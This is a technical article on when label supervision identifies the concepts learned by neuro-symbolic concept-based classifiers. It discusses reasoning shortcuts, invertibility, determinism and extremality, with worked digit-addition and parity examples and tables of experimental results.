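# When Labels Determine the Concepts a Model Learns: Identifiability, Invertibility and Determinism

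## The question, the setup and the two assumptions

A concept-based model is a classifier that works in two steps. A concept extractor, usually a neural network, maps an input to values for a small number of human-readable properties, called concepts. An inference layer then maps the concepts to a label. In a simplified driving task, the input is a dashcam image, the two concepts are "red light" and "pedestrian", and the label is "stop" or "go". The correct label is "stop" if either concept is present. People build classifiers this way so that they can inspect the concepts behind a decision and reuse the extractor in other tasks with the same concepts.

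Both advantages vanish if the concepts do not mean what their names suggest, and training often includes no direct check that they do. To supervise the concepts, somebody has to record whether each image shows a red light and whether it shows a pedestrian. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) notes that such annotations are expensive, and that researchers have turned instead to annotations from large pretrained models, which can be unreliable, or to methods that need none. The training data therefore often contain only inputs and labels, and the concepts are trained only through the label they lead to. If the extractor outputs "red light" for every pedestrian, the car still stops, and the training loss does not penalize the mistake.

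Research on identifiability concerns when such mix-ups are impossible because the labels, together with assumptions about the data and the model, leave only one possible mapping from inputs to concepts.

### The model in symbols

Write x for the input, c = (c1, …, ck) for a vector of concept values and y for the label. The extractor f maps x to a probability distribution over concept vectors, and the inference layer β maps concepts to a distribution over labels. A common way to handle an uncertain extractor is to sum over the possibilities:

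p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) · p(c | x)

The probability of a label is the total probability of the concept vectors that lead to it. If the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and, independently, 0.2 to a pedestrian, the model outputs "stop" with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Fuzzy-logic layers use other formulas to combine uncertain concepts, but they give the same result as the sum when the extractor puts all its probability on a single concept vector.

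In some models, engineers write the inference layer as a rule, like the traffic rule above, and training only adjusts the extractor. These models belong to neuro-symbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with explicit logic. Other models learn the inference layer from the same labels as the extractor. The basic results are about the easier case, where the rule is given.

### What identifiability means

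A part of a model is identifiable if the data distribution and the model assumptions determine it, either uniquely or up to a stated set of harmless changes, such as reordering concepts that nobody has named in advance. In the tutorial *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) apply this to training by asking whether, with unlimited data, the true extractor is the only one that maximises the log-likelihood of the labels. The log-likelihood, which standard training increases, is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label.

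Identifiability differs from label accuracy, which describes one trained model and can be perfect even when the concepts are wrong. Identifiability is a property of the learning problem, meaning the rule, the data distribution and the class of allowed models taken together. When it fails, a model may still learn the right concepts, but only because of something other than the labels, perhaps the starting weights or a quirk of the architecture.

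A shortage of data is also a different problem. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) use likelihood to separate the two. Wrong concepts with a sub-par likelihood should, at least ideally, disappear with more examples or better training. Wrong concepts with the maximal likelihood remain despite both, and they call these reasoning shortcuts. They give the example of three bits whose label is their parity (whether the number of ones is odd). Each of the two labels fits four of the eight bit vectors, so the labels don't determine the bits even when the data set contains every combination.

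### Where the data come from

Judging a learned concept wrong requires a true concept to compare it with, so the theory assumes that every input has true concepts g = (g1, …, gk) and writes c for the values the model predicts. In the driving task, g represents whether there was a pedestrian in the street, and c represents whether the model reports one. The training data contain x and y but not g. A function f* maps each input to a distribution over true concepts, and a function β* maps true concepts to a distribution over labels. When the rule is given, β equals β* on every concept vector, so training only has to find f.

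Two further terms do most of the work in the proofs. The support is the set of true concept vectors that occur in the training data with non-zero probability. If no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian at once, the vector (1, 1) lies outside the support. The other term, the concept map, describes the extractor without reference to pixels:

α(g) = E[f(x) | g]

α(g) is the average output of f over all inputs whose true concepts are g. Suppose an extractor for handwritten digits outputs 1 with certainty on 90% of the images of a one, and 7 with certainty on the rest. Then α(1) puts probability 0.9 on 1 and 0.1 on 7. A second extractor that assigns probability 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 7 on every image of a one has the same α(1), so the concept map loses some information about f. It loses none when α(g) puts all its probability on one vector, because an average of distributions can do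 this only if almost all of the distributions put all their probability on that vector.

The intended concept map is the identity, which sends each g to itself with certainty. A reasoning shortcut is any other concept map that yields every training label under the given rule. If the model also learns the rule, a joint reasoning shortcut is a learned pair of concept map and inference layer that fits all labels but is not equivalent to the true pair.

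### Invertibility and determinism

Most of the known results need two assumptions. Invertibility means that each input determines its true concepts:

p*(g | x) = 1 if g = f*(x), and 0 otherwise.

Determinism means that each vector of true concepts determines exactly one label:

p*(y | g) = 1 if y = β*(g), and 0 otherwise.

Invertibility is violated if, for example, a night-time image is too dark for anyone to tell whether a pedestrian is there. Determinism is violated if drivers in a data set sometimes stop and sometimes go when facing the same scene, at least if the concepts leave out whatever made them act differently. Marconato and colleagues consider both assumptions satisfied in two standard benchmarks, one on adding handwritten digits and one on driving.

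Invertibility makes the identity the right target. With it, the true extractor f* outputs g with certainty on every input whose true concepts are g. Its average output over those inputs is therefore also g with certainty, so its concept map is the identity. If a learned concept map differs from the identity on the support, the model must be at fault. This inference fails without invertibility, because even the true extractor spreads its probability when an image is ambiguous.

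Determinism means that g fixes the label y. Since the input fixes g, every input has one correct label, β*(f*(x)), and the best possible model gives that label probability 1. With the summing layer, a model therefore fits the data perfectly if and only if, for every g in the support, every concept vector with nonzero probability under α(g) has the label β*(g). One can check this condition on a finite table of concept vectors without looking at any images, which also makes it possible to count shortcuts.

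Invertibility concerns the step between inputs and concepts. Neither assumption guarantees that the concepts can be recovered from the label. For example, clean images of digits satisfy both assumptions, but if the label is the sum of the digits, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 both give 4. Requiring β* to be injective, so that no two combinations of concepts share a label, would be a third, separate condition, and most interesting rules fail it.

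### One assumption under several names

Papers state the assumption about inputs differently, and the direction of the mapping called f has changed over time. In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues use f for a generator, a function that takes the true concepts and a style, such as handwriting, and produces the input. They assume f is invertible and smooth in the style. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, a short workshop paper by Marconato, Teso and Passerini from the same year, omits the style for brevity. For true concepts g, the input is then f(g) and the label is h(g), where h corresponds to β*, and the true extractor is the inverse of f.

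Under the heading "Invertibility", Bortolotti and colleagues assume that the input determines the concepts, g = f*(x). This is slightly weaker than assuming that the generator is invertible. If the generator is invertible, both the concepts and the style can be recovered from the input, and discarding the style gives g = f*(x). But g = f*(x) can also hold when the generator is not invertible. For example, if two different pen movements produce exactly the same image of a 4, the image determines the digit but not the style.

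The August 2026 version of the tutorial splits the assumption about f* into "completeness" and "extrapolability". Completeness means that f* retains everything in the input that bears on the label, so applying β* to the output of f* gives the true label distribution. That output may still be spread over several concept vectors. Completeness fails when the concept space is too small for the labels, as when a label is a sum above 18 but the concepts are only two digits. Extrapolability is the further requirement that f* put all its probability on a single vector, which is the 2025 condition g = f*(x) in different notation. The assumption about labels has changed only in name, from A2 in 2023 to "deterministic knowledge" in 2025 and "determinism" in 2026.

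The split matters because the most basic result in the area needs only completeness. No version, from the invertible generator of 2023 to the pair of 2026, requires β* to be injective. The workshop paper comes closest to making this explicit. It requires only that h reach every label and that there be at least as many concept vectors as labels, so many vectors can share a label.

### When a model reaches maximum likelihood

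The basic result is a condition for a perfect fit. Under completeness, a model with extractor f and inference layer β reaches the maximum likelihood if and only if

β(f(x)) = β*(f*(x)) for almost every training input x,

where "almost every" allows exceptions of total probability zero. The proof rests on a decomposition that Bortolotti and colleagues also use, here written for one input at a time. Fix x, let q be the true label distribution β*(f*(x)), and let r be the model's label distribution β(f(x)). The expected log-probability of the label is

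Σ_y q(y) log r(y) = − H(q) − KL(q ‖ r).

The entropy H(q) measures how unpredictable the label is given x, and it does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ r), the sum of q(y) log(q(y)/r(y)) over the labels, is never negative and is zero only if r equals q. So the model does best at this input exactly when r = q. It can do this at every input simultaneously because the true extractor is among the candidates. Any model whose r differs from q on a set of inputs with positive probability has a lower average log-likelihood, which proves the claim. If invertibility and determinism both hold, each input has only one possible label, so H(q) is zero and the highest attainable log-likelihood is also zero. Determinism alone does not ensure this, because an input that does not determine its concepts may not determine its label either.

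In this condition f appears only inside β, so changes to f that β discards do not affect the likelihood. The negative result of Marconato and colleagues follows from this. Suppose the extractor is unrestricted, so that f may be any function from inputs to distributions over concept vectors. Suppose also that β* is not injective, so that two different concept distributions, u and v, lead to the same label distribution, and that this label distribution occurs in the data. On each input with this label distribution, the output of f* differs from at least one of u and v, so we can replace that output with the one it differs from without changing the label distribution. If we leave f* unchanged on all other inputs, the new extractor meets the condition and so reaches the maximum likelihood, but it is not f*.

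The data in this argument are already unlimited and the rule is already exact, so more examples or a more careful statement of the same rule would not fix the problem. If β* is injective, however, the condition reduces to f(x) = f*(x) on the training inputs, so the extractor is identifiable there.

### Two rules for two bits

An example with two binary concepts, c1 and c2, is enough to show both outcomes. It compares the rule y = 2c1 + c2 with the rule y = c1 OR c2, assuming that invertibility and determinism hold and that all four combinations of concept values occur in training.

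| Rule | Label of (0, 0) | Label of (0, 1) | Label of (1, 0) | Label of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c1 + c2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| c1 or c2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first rule reads the two bits as a binary number, so each label belongs to exactly one concept vector and gives the same information as direct concept supervision. An optimal model must give the correct label probability 1, and with the summing layer it can only do so by putting all its probability on that vector. Marconato and colleagues derive the general result in the workshop paper. With an unrestricted extractor, training on labels can recover the true concepts only if each label follows from a single concept vector. They add that neuro-symbolic tasks seldom meet this requirement.

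With other inference layers, the argument for 2c1 + c2 needs one more condition. A layer might reach probability 1 for a label by mixing concept vectors that imply different labels, and the mixture would then be a second optimum. Extremality rules this out by requiring that the layer never gain label probability by spreading belief over such vectors. The summing layer satisfies extremality.

The label 0 still fixes the vector (0, 0) under "or", the driving rule from the beginning. A perfectly fitted model has therefore learned to recognise inputs in which neither concept is present. The label 1 leaves three possible vectors, and the training data do not distinguish between them. The extractor may output (1, 0) for all such inputs, swap the two concepts, put half its probability on (1, 0) and half on (0, 1), or choose according to some other feature of the input, such as the weather. Even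 among the concept maps that send each vector to a single vector, 27 fit every label, and only one of them is the identity. Another sends (0, 1) to (1, 0), (1, 0) to (1, 1) and (1, 1) to (0, 1). If the four combinations are equally frequent, a model with this map predicts every label correctly but the concept vector correctly on only a quarter of the inputs.

Injectivity has to be checked over all the concept vectors that the model can output, including those that don't occur in the training data. Suppose the training set for "or" contains only the combinations (0, 0) and (1, 0). The rule is injective on these two vectors, but the extractor can still output (0, 1) or (1, 1) for inputs whose true concepts are (1, 0), since all three vectors give the label 1. Under 2c1 + c2, if (1, 1) is left out of training, the extractor is still fixed on the other three combinations. But no label constrains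 it on inputs with both concepts present, so the concept map can take any value at (1, 1). Marconato and colleagues count such a map as a reasoning shortcut too, even though all concepts are correct on the training distribution.

So far, the extractor could be any function of the whole input, but many real architectures are more restricted. If the two bits appear in two separate images, a designer can use a separate extractor, which predicts each concept from its own part of the input (a shared one applies the same function to every part). Under "or", a separate extractor is enough to make the concepts identifiable, even though the rule is not injective. The label of (0, 0) forces the prediction for each part to be 0 when its true bit is 0. Given this, the label of (0, 1) forces the prediction for the second part to be 1 when its bit is 1, and the label of (1, 0) does the same for the first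 part. This argument doesn't carry over directly to a single dashcam image with a red light and a pedestrian somewhere in it, because the image isn't already divided into one part per concept.

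## Two sums of handwritten digits: what extra data and supervision rule out

In the tutorial, Marconato and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a training set of only two examples. The first is a pair of images, a handwritten 4 and a handwritten 5, with the label 9. The second shows a 3 and a 2 and has the label 5. The rule is addition, and one shared extractor reads each image separately. Its concept map therefore comes down to one value α(d) for each digit d, and it fits the labels if

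α(4) + α(5) = 9 and α(3) + α(2) = 5.

The first equation has ten solutions, because α(4) can be any digit from 0 to 9 and α(5) is then 9 − α(4). The second has six, because α(3) can only be a digit from 0 to 5. So 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit both equations, and only one is intended. The tutorial gives one of the other 59, which maps the 4 to 3, the 5 to 6, the 3 to 1 and the 2 to 4. The tutorial does not count the assignments; the counts for digit tasks in this section are new, and readers can check them by hand.

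The counts assume clean images, so that invertibility holds, and exclude the six digits that never occur in training. They include only extractors that give each digit a single value with certainty. With the summing layer, this restriction excludes no extractor that predicts the sums perfectly, because the sum of two independently predicted digits can be certain only if both digits are. Any image of a 4 can occur beside any image of a 5, so all the 4s must get the same value.

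### Six ways to repair the task

| Change to the task | Added condition | Fitting assignments |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Different digits must get different values | α(4), α(5), α(3), α(2) all differ | 6 × 6 = 36 |
| Second label: is the first digit larger? | α(4) < α(5), α(3) > α(2) | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| One concept label, for the digit 4 | α(4) = 4 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Second label: the product | α(4)·α(5) = 20, α(3)·α(2) = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
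| Two extra labels: product and comparison | both of the above | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Two more sums: 5 + 5 = 10, 5 + 3 = 8 | 2α(5) = 10, α(5) + α(3) = 8 | 1 |

The values of α(3) and α(2) are {0, 5}, {1, 4} or {2, 3}, in either order, which gives six choices for α(3). For each choice, α(4) cannot be either value in the pair, or either of the two values that would make α(5) equal to one of them. This leaves six values for α(4), so there are 6 × 6 = 36 possibilities.

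A 2023 theorem of Marconato and colleagues counts the deterministic concept maps that the extractor can realise and that produce the right label on the whole support. They identify four things that can be altered to change this number: the rule, the support, the training objective and the family of extractors.

### A second label changes the rule

Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that, if invertibility and determinism hold, training on several tasks with the same concepts has the same deterministic optima as training on one task whose rule is the conjunction of theirs. A map remains an optimum only if it fits every task, so adding a task can never increase the number of optima. How many it removes depends on the task. The comparison removes the assignment described above, which gives the 3 a smaller value than the 2, but not the variant that maps the 3 to 4 and the 2 to 1.

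For these two examples, the intended map is not the only one that predicts both labels when the sum is paired with the product instead, although Marconato and colleagues recommend this pairing in the tutorial and state that it is. An extractor that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 × 4 = 20, and one that swaps 2 and 3 still gets the sum 5 and the product 6. Two numbers with sum s and product p are the solutions of t² − st + p = 0, so the two labels determine the values in a pair but not their order. Each of the two pairs can come out in either order, which gives the four assignments in the table. The comparison depends on the order, so adding it leaves only the intended assignment.

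Labels for both the sum and the product can be enough to identify the digits when the training pairs overlap. Marconato and colleagues tested this on the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). With the sums alone, two assignments fit the labels, the intended one and one that maps 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 0, 1 and 4. With the products alone, 1 and 3 can be swapped, and 2 can take any value because it appears only with 0. Only the intended assignment fits both the sums and the products.

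The experiment compared three kinds of model. DeepProbLog uses the summing layer. The Semantic Loss penalises a neural network for breaking the rule, but a separate neural layer predicts the labels. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic. Models were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. Trained on both tasks, they scored between 98.3 and 99.8 on the concepts. With the sums alone, all three scored 0.0 on the concepts, which is what the alternative assignment would produce, since it gets all four digits wrong. The Semantic Loss is the clearest case because it still scored 99.5 on the labels. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks reached only about 68 and 67 on the labels, so they failed partly because they did not fit the data.

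That result also shows that the number of fitting assignments does not give the probability of learning the correct one. With the Semantic Loss, one of the two fitting assignments was correct, but the average concept score over ten runs was zero.

### More sums widen the support

The two extra sums in the last row of the table also come from Marconato and colleagues. The shared extractor assigns both images in 5 + 5 the same value, so 2α(5) = 10 and α(5) = 5. Then 4 + 5 = 9 gives α(4) = 4, 5 + 3 = 8 gives α(3) = 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 gives α(2) = 2.

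Adding either sum alone would leave six assignments. The sum 5 + 5 determines the 4 and the 5 but doesn't further constrain the 3 and the 2. The sum 5 + 3 links all four digits, but raising α(4) and α(3) by one while lowering α(5) and α(2) by one still changes none of the three sums.

### The family of extractors

The step from 5 + 5 = 10 to α(5) = 5 works only because both images share an extractor. If the first and second images have separate extractors that need not agree, a 5 in second place can get any value from 2 to 9, and a 2 in second place any value from 0 to 5. The four sums then determine the remaining values, which leaves 8 × 6 = 48 assignments instead of one. If a single network reads both images together, it can pick any pair of values with the right sum for each example, which allows 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 assignments.

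With only the original two sums, all three designs leave exactly 60. No digit occurs in both examples or in both positions, so sharing the extractor rules out nothing further. Restricting the extractor and widening the support each have little effect here without the other.

### Reconstruction and concept labels change the objective

A reconstruction penalty adds a second network, the decoder, which redraws the input from the predicted concepts and a separate description of style. If the extractor labels both the 2 and the 5 as 4, the decoder lacks the information to draw the right digit, and the loss goes up. An assignment that only renames the digits keeps them distinct and does not raise the loss, so 35 wrong assignments remain.

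Even the figure of 36 depends on assuming that the decoder redraws each image from its own digit value. The 2023 theorem of Marconato and colleagues guarantees only that different concept vectors stay different, and it assumes that the networks separate content from style. In the two-sum task, the vectors (4, 5) and (3, 2) have different labels, so every fitting map already keeps them different and the theorem's condition removes none of the 60.

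The workshop paper by Marconato and colleagues gives closed formulas for the count when the extractor is unrestricted and every concept vector occurs in training. Let n be the number of concept vectors that share a given label, and m the number of those for which the training data include the true concepts. The count is a product over the labels. The three-bit parity task, where n = 4 for both labels, illustrates the size of each effect.

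| Training signal | Factor for each label | Three-bit parity, m = 3 where concepts are given |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | nⁿ | 65,536 |
| Labels and reconstruction | n! | 576 |
| Labels and some concept labels | nⁿ⁻ᵐ | 16 |
| All three | (n − m)! | 1 |

Without reconstruction, concept labels must cover all eight bit vectors to rule out every map except the intended one. With reconstruction, six are enough, three for each parity, because the fourth vector of each parity can then map only to the one vector still unused. Marconato and colleagues point out that the supervision needed grows in proportion to the number of concept combinations, which is exponential in the number of concepts. When they trained small networks on the parity task without concept labels, the networks learned shortcuts both with and without reconstruction.

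Concept labels rule out much more in the two-sum task. Labeling the digit 4 also determines the 5, through the sum, and one more label, for either the 3 or the 2, determines the rest. The shared extractor applies what it learns about a digit to every pair containing that digit, whereas an unrestricted extractor could assign the same digit a different value in each combination.

The count is an idealisation in which one label for the digit 4 fixes how the model reads every image of a 4. In practice, annotators label individual images, and a flexible network can memorise a handful of labelled 4s and read the others differently.

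Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, propose a way to get more benefit from a few labelled images, which Marconato and colleagues describe in the tutorial. For each concept value, the method averages the embeddings (the network's internal vector representations) of a few labelled images to form a prototype. The extractor then assigns a new image to concept values according to its distance from each prototype. Alongside the usual training on the rule, an extra loss term trains the network to classify the labelled images correctly by the same distances.

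The guarantee holds only if the concept values form separable clusters in the embedding space. One labelled example per value then reduces the number of deterministic shortcuts to the same level as full concept supervision. The method replaces most of the annotation with this assumption, which is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for concepts without a distinct appearance. Marconato and colleagues rate prototypes as preventing all shortcuts on arithmetic benchmarks and on two benchmarks with simple geometric objects, but not on a driving benchmark.

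### Remedies without a guarantee

Several popular remedies come with no proof that they lower the count. Marconato and colleagues list five:

- entropy terms
- smoothing
- contrastive learning, which trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones
- training on concept values that a program infers backwards from the label
- editing the rule by hand

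An entropy term rewards the extractor for spreading its predictions evenly over the concept values across a batch of inputs. In the two-sum task, if both examples are equally frequent, the intended assignment uses four values equally often. The 35 wrong assignments that keep the digits distinct also do this, so the term has the same value for all 36.

Smoothing keeps the extractor from becoming certain about any concept vector. This excludes every deterministic shortcut, but also the intended extractor, which is deterministic too. It does not exclude shortcuts that split the probability evenly between two concept vectors with the same label, as in the "or" example. Yang and colleagues proved that smoothing can reduce the gap between concept error and label error, but this gap does not measure the number of shortcuts.

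### The MNIST-EvenOdd experiment

Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction, entropy and concept labels on a larger version of the same problem. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The training set contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. No pair mixed even and odd digits, so a model can exchange the two groups and still get every sum right. For instance, it can read 4 + 8 as 9 + 3. All models processed the two digits separately. The team tuned them for label performance on a validation set and averaged the test scores over ten runs.

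Each cell below gives the label F1 followed by the concept F1.

| Added to label training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction, entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
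| Reconstruction, concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy, concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without any remedy, Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 on the labels and 0.3 on the concepts. This is a clear shortcut, because these models derive their labels from the concepts through the rule. Marconato and colleagues treat a concept score below 95 as a typical sign of a shortcut. Only three of the 24 cells are above 95, and all three combine entropy with concept labels.

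Reconstruction achieved little, although a theorem supports it, while entropy, which has no such theorem, was part of every success. The theorems apply only to models that satisfy all their training terms perfectly, and many of these models did not. For example, adding reconstruction to Logic Tensor Networks lowered the label score from 98.1 to 76.3, so training had not found a map that fits the sums. An entropy term may steer training towards a better solution without eliminating the others. The Semantic Loss never scored above 61.5 on the concepts. Marconato and colleagues suspect its separate label layer, which lets the model predict the right sum from the wrong digits.

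## All sums of two digits: a task whose labels fix the concepts

The two sums in the previous section left 60 ways to read the digits. The standard version of the task, MNIST-Add, has training examples for every pair from (0, 0) to (9, 9). Its labels are also just sums, but only one reading of the digits fits them all. For this reason, Bortolotti and colleagues use the task as a sanity check, and DeepProbLog reached a concept F1 of 0.99 on it in their experiments. However, the result depends on designing the extractor to read each image separately.

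### The proof for certain extractors

Suppose one shared extractor reads both images and is certain about every digit, so its concept map assigns one value α(c) to each digit c. Ten of the hundred pairs are doubles, from (0, 0) to (9, 9). The double (c, c) has the label 2c, and the model predicts 2α(c) because both images show the same digit. A perfect fit therefore requires 2α(c) = 2c, so these ten pairs alone are enough to prove that α(c) = c for every digit.

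If the first and second images have different extractors, α₁ and α₂, the doubles no longer suffice. The labels now require

α₁(a) + α₂(b) = a + b for all digits a and b,

which we can rearrange to α₁(a) − a = b − α₂(b). The left side does not depend on b and the right side does not depend on a, so both must equal some constant t. The first extractor adds t to every digit, and the second subtracts t from every digit.

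Such a shift leaves every sum unchanged, but the range of digits rules it out. If t is positive, the first extractor has to read a 9 as 9 + t, which is not a digit. If t is negative, it has to read a 0 as a negative number. So t must be 0. If the designer had allowed concept values from −1 to 10, three solutions would fit the same labels, with t = −1, 0 and 1.

Now let a single network see both images at once and output any pair of digits it likes. One pair has the sum 0, two pairs have the sum 1, and so on up to ten pairs for the sum 9, after which the numbers fall again to one pair for the sum 18. As in the parity task, a label shared by n concept vectors contributes a factor of nⁿ, so multiplying over all sums gives

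10¹⁰ × (1¹ × 2² × 3³ × … × 9⁹)² ≈ 5 × 10⁷⁸

concept maps that fit every label. The rule and the training data are the same as before, so the separation of the two images is what identifies the digits.

### Extremality and uncertain extractors

The counts above include only concept maps that send each vector to a single vector. An extractor can also split its probability between vectors, for example by giving a 4 some chance of being a 3. Ruling this out requires extremality, the condition mentioned earlier for the rule 2c₁ + c₂.

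Bortolotti and colleagues define it formally. Write δ_c for the distribution that puts all its probability on the concept vector c, and β(·)_y for the probability that the layer gives to label y. Take any two vectors c and c′ whose most probable labels differ. Extremality requires, for every λ strictly between 0 and 1,

max_y β(λδ_c + (1 − λ)δ_c′)_y < max( max_y β(δ_c)_y , max_y β(δ_c′)_y ).

A mixture of the two vectors gives every label less probability than the better of the two gives its own label. For example, if an extractor puts 0.7 on (1, 3) and 0.3 on (1, 4), the summing layer gives probability 0.7 to the sum 4 and 0.3 to the sum 5. Either vector alone would give its sum probability 1.

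With this assumption, counting deterministic shortcuts is enough. In the tutorial, Marconato and colleagues state the theorem for a model that is given the rule, assuming invertibility, determinism and extremality. If no deterministic shortcut exists, every maximum-likelihood model has the identity as its concept map, and its extractor equals the true one on the training inputs. Bortolotti and colleagues prove a more general version in which the model also learns the rule.

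Their proof mixes two deterministic maps. One is the identity, which fits the labels. The other is any different map a, which cannot fit them, since the number of shortcuts is zero. So there is a concept vector g in the support for which a(g) has the wrong label. Now consider an extractor whose concept map is λ times the identity plus (1 − λ) times a. It can produce this average over the images of g in two ways:

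- It may be certain about each image but output a(g) on a fraction 1 − λ of them. The model then predicts the wrong label on those images.
- It may split its probability between g and a(g) on individual images. By extremality, no label then has probability 1 on such an image, but determinism and invertibility mean that an optimal model must give the correct label probability 1.

Either way the likelihood is below the maximum.

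As printed, the condition restricts only mixtures of two concept vectors, but an uncertain extractor may spread its probability over three or more. One could construct a contrived layer that satisfies the condition for every mixture of two but violates it for mixtures of three, and the theorem would fail for that layer. The summing layer avoids this problem because its condition for a perfect fit applies to any number of vectors.

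The tutorial also lists fuzzy-logic layers as extremal if they use t-norms, which extend "and" to degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and the matching functions for "or". This seems too broad. In Łukasiewicz logic, which uses a well-known t-norm, "a or b" has the truth value min(1, a + b). Suppose an extractor for the driving task gives probability 0.5 to (0, 0) and 0.5 to (1, 1). Each concept then has the truth value 0.5, and the layer outputs "stop" with full certainty, although (0, 0) means "go". The mixture predicts "stop" with the same certainty as (1, 1) alone, so the layer violates the condition.

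### Why the inequality must be strict

Bortolotti and colleagues wrote the condition with ≤ in their February 2025 preprint. The published version and the tutorial use the strict inequality, which the theorem requires.

A layer that applies the rule only to the most probable concept vector shows why. It gives some label probability 1 for any mixture of two vectors, just as it does for each vector alone, so it satisfies the condition with ≤ but not with <.

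With this layer and the rule 2c₁ + c₂, which has no deterministic shortcuts if all four vectors occur in training, an extractor can still assign probability 0.6 to the true vector and 0.4 to the vector with both bits flipped. The most probable vector is always the true one, so the model predicts every label with certainty and reaches the maximum likelihood, even though its concept map is not the identity. With ≤, the theorem would imply that this model cannot exist.

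The damage is limited in this example. The layer's choices of most probable vector form a deterministic extractor that fits the labels, and only the correct deterministic extractor fits them. The labels don't determine how much probability the extractor gives to the alternatives, so a user could trust the predicted concepts but not the stated confidence.

Deep Symbolic Learning, a method that learns rules and concepts together, uses a layer of this kind at prediction time. Bortolotti and colleagues apply the theorem to it by treating the selected vector, rather than the underlying probabilities, as the extractor's output. The rest of the model is then a look-up table, which satisfies extremality.

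### Whether the theorem covers separate extractors

As the two-bit rules showed, an unrestricted extractor has no deterministic shortcuts only if every concept vector occurs in training and no two share a label. Addition does not meet this requirement, so the theorem is useful here only if it also holds for separate extractors.

The proof does not establish this. Bortolotti and colleagues allow the extractor to be any function, so every uncertain concept map is a weighted average of deterministic ones, and every such average can be produced by some extractor. Both statements can fail when the model processes the images separately.

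A separate extractor cannot produce some averages of deterministic maps. An example is the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. With a shared extractor, two deterministic maps fit all the labels: the identity and the map that swaps 0 and 1. Averaging them equally gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) probability 0.5 each when the bits differ. A separate extractor can give each bit probability 0.5 of being 1, but the four combinations then have probability 0.25 each, so the model gives the correct label only probability 0.5.

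Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, where they prove that models with independent concepts can represent such mixtures only in extremely rare cases. They also trained a shared extractor on images of zeros and ones. It learned to predict the labels in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them it swapped the two digits. A network with one output for each of the four combinations, trained with a different loss, learned to split its probability equally between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

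Conversely, a shared extractor can produce concept maps that are not averages of deterministic shared maps. Suppose it classifies every 4 as a 3 or a 5, each with probability 0.5. For a pair of 4s, it gives probability 0.25 to each of (3, 3), (3, 5), (5, 3) and (5, 5). A deterministic shared map always assigns both 4s the same digit, so any average of such maps gives (3, 5) zero probability for that pair.

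For addition, a short argument avoids the problem. It proves the earlier remark that a sum of independently predicted digits can be certain only if both digits are. Draw two images of the digit c independently, and let C₁ and C₂ be digits sampled from the shared extractor's output for each image. The two are independent because the extractor processes the images separately. With the summing layer, a perfect fit means that C₁ + C₂ always equals 2c, so

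Var(C₁) + Var(C₂) = Var(C₁ + C₂) = 0.

Variances cannot be negative, so both are zero and each digit is constant. Both digits have the same distribution and add up to 2c, so each equals c. The extractor must therefore put all its probability on c for almost every image of a c.

If there are two different extractors, the same calculation for each pair (a, b) shows that both must be certain. The argument about shifting by t then applies.

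The theorem's conclusion also holds for separate extractors under other rules, at least with the summing layer. Suppose an uncertain extractor fits the labels perfectly but sometimes gives probability to a wrong value. For each true value of each concept, choose one value to which the extractor gives nonzero probability, and choose a wrong one where possible. Because the parts are independent, every combination of these choices has nonzero probability for some images, so it must give the right label. The choices therefore form a deterministic shortcut. If there are no deterministic shortcuts, there can't be uncertain ones. For a shared extractor, the choice must be the same for every position.

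Independent outputs alone are not enough to identify the digits. If a network sees both images but outputs a separate probability distribution for each digit, the variance argument still applies to each pair of images. An optimal network must therefore be certain about both digits, but it can be wrong about them. If the sum is 4, it can output (0, 4), (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) or (4, 0), and all 5 × 10⁷⁸ concept maps remain possible.

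These five optima are also isolated from one another. To move from (1, 3) to (2, 2), the network has to pass through outputs that give some probability to wrong sums. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that when a model treats concepts as independent given the input, the minima of its loss are usually highly disconnected, and training pushes the model towards overconfident predictions.

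### From perfect fit to small errors

A model trained on finitely many examples will usually get some labels wrong. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) shows when a low label error still guarantees a low concept error. In its basic setting, each training example has k images drawn independently from the same distribution. One classifier processes every image, and a known rule gives the label.

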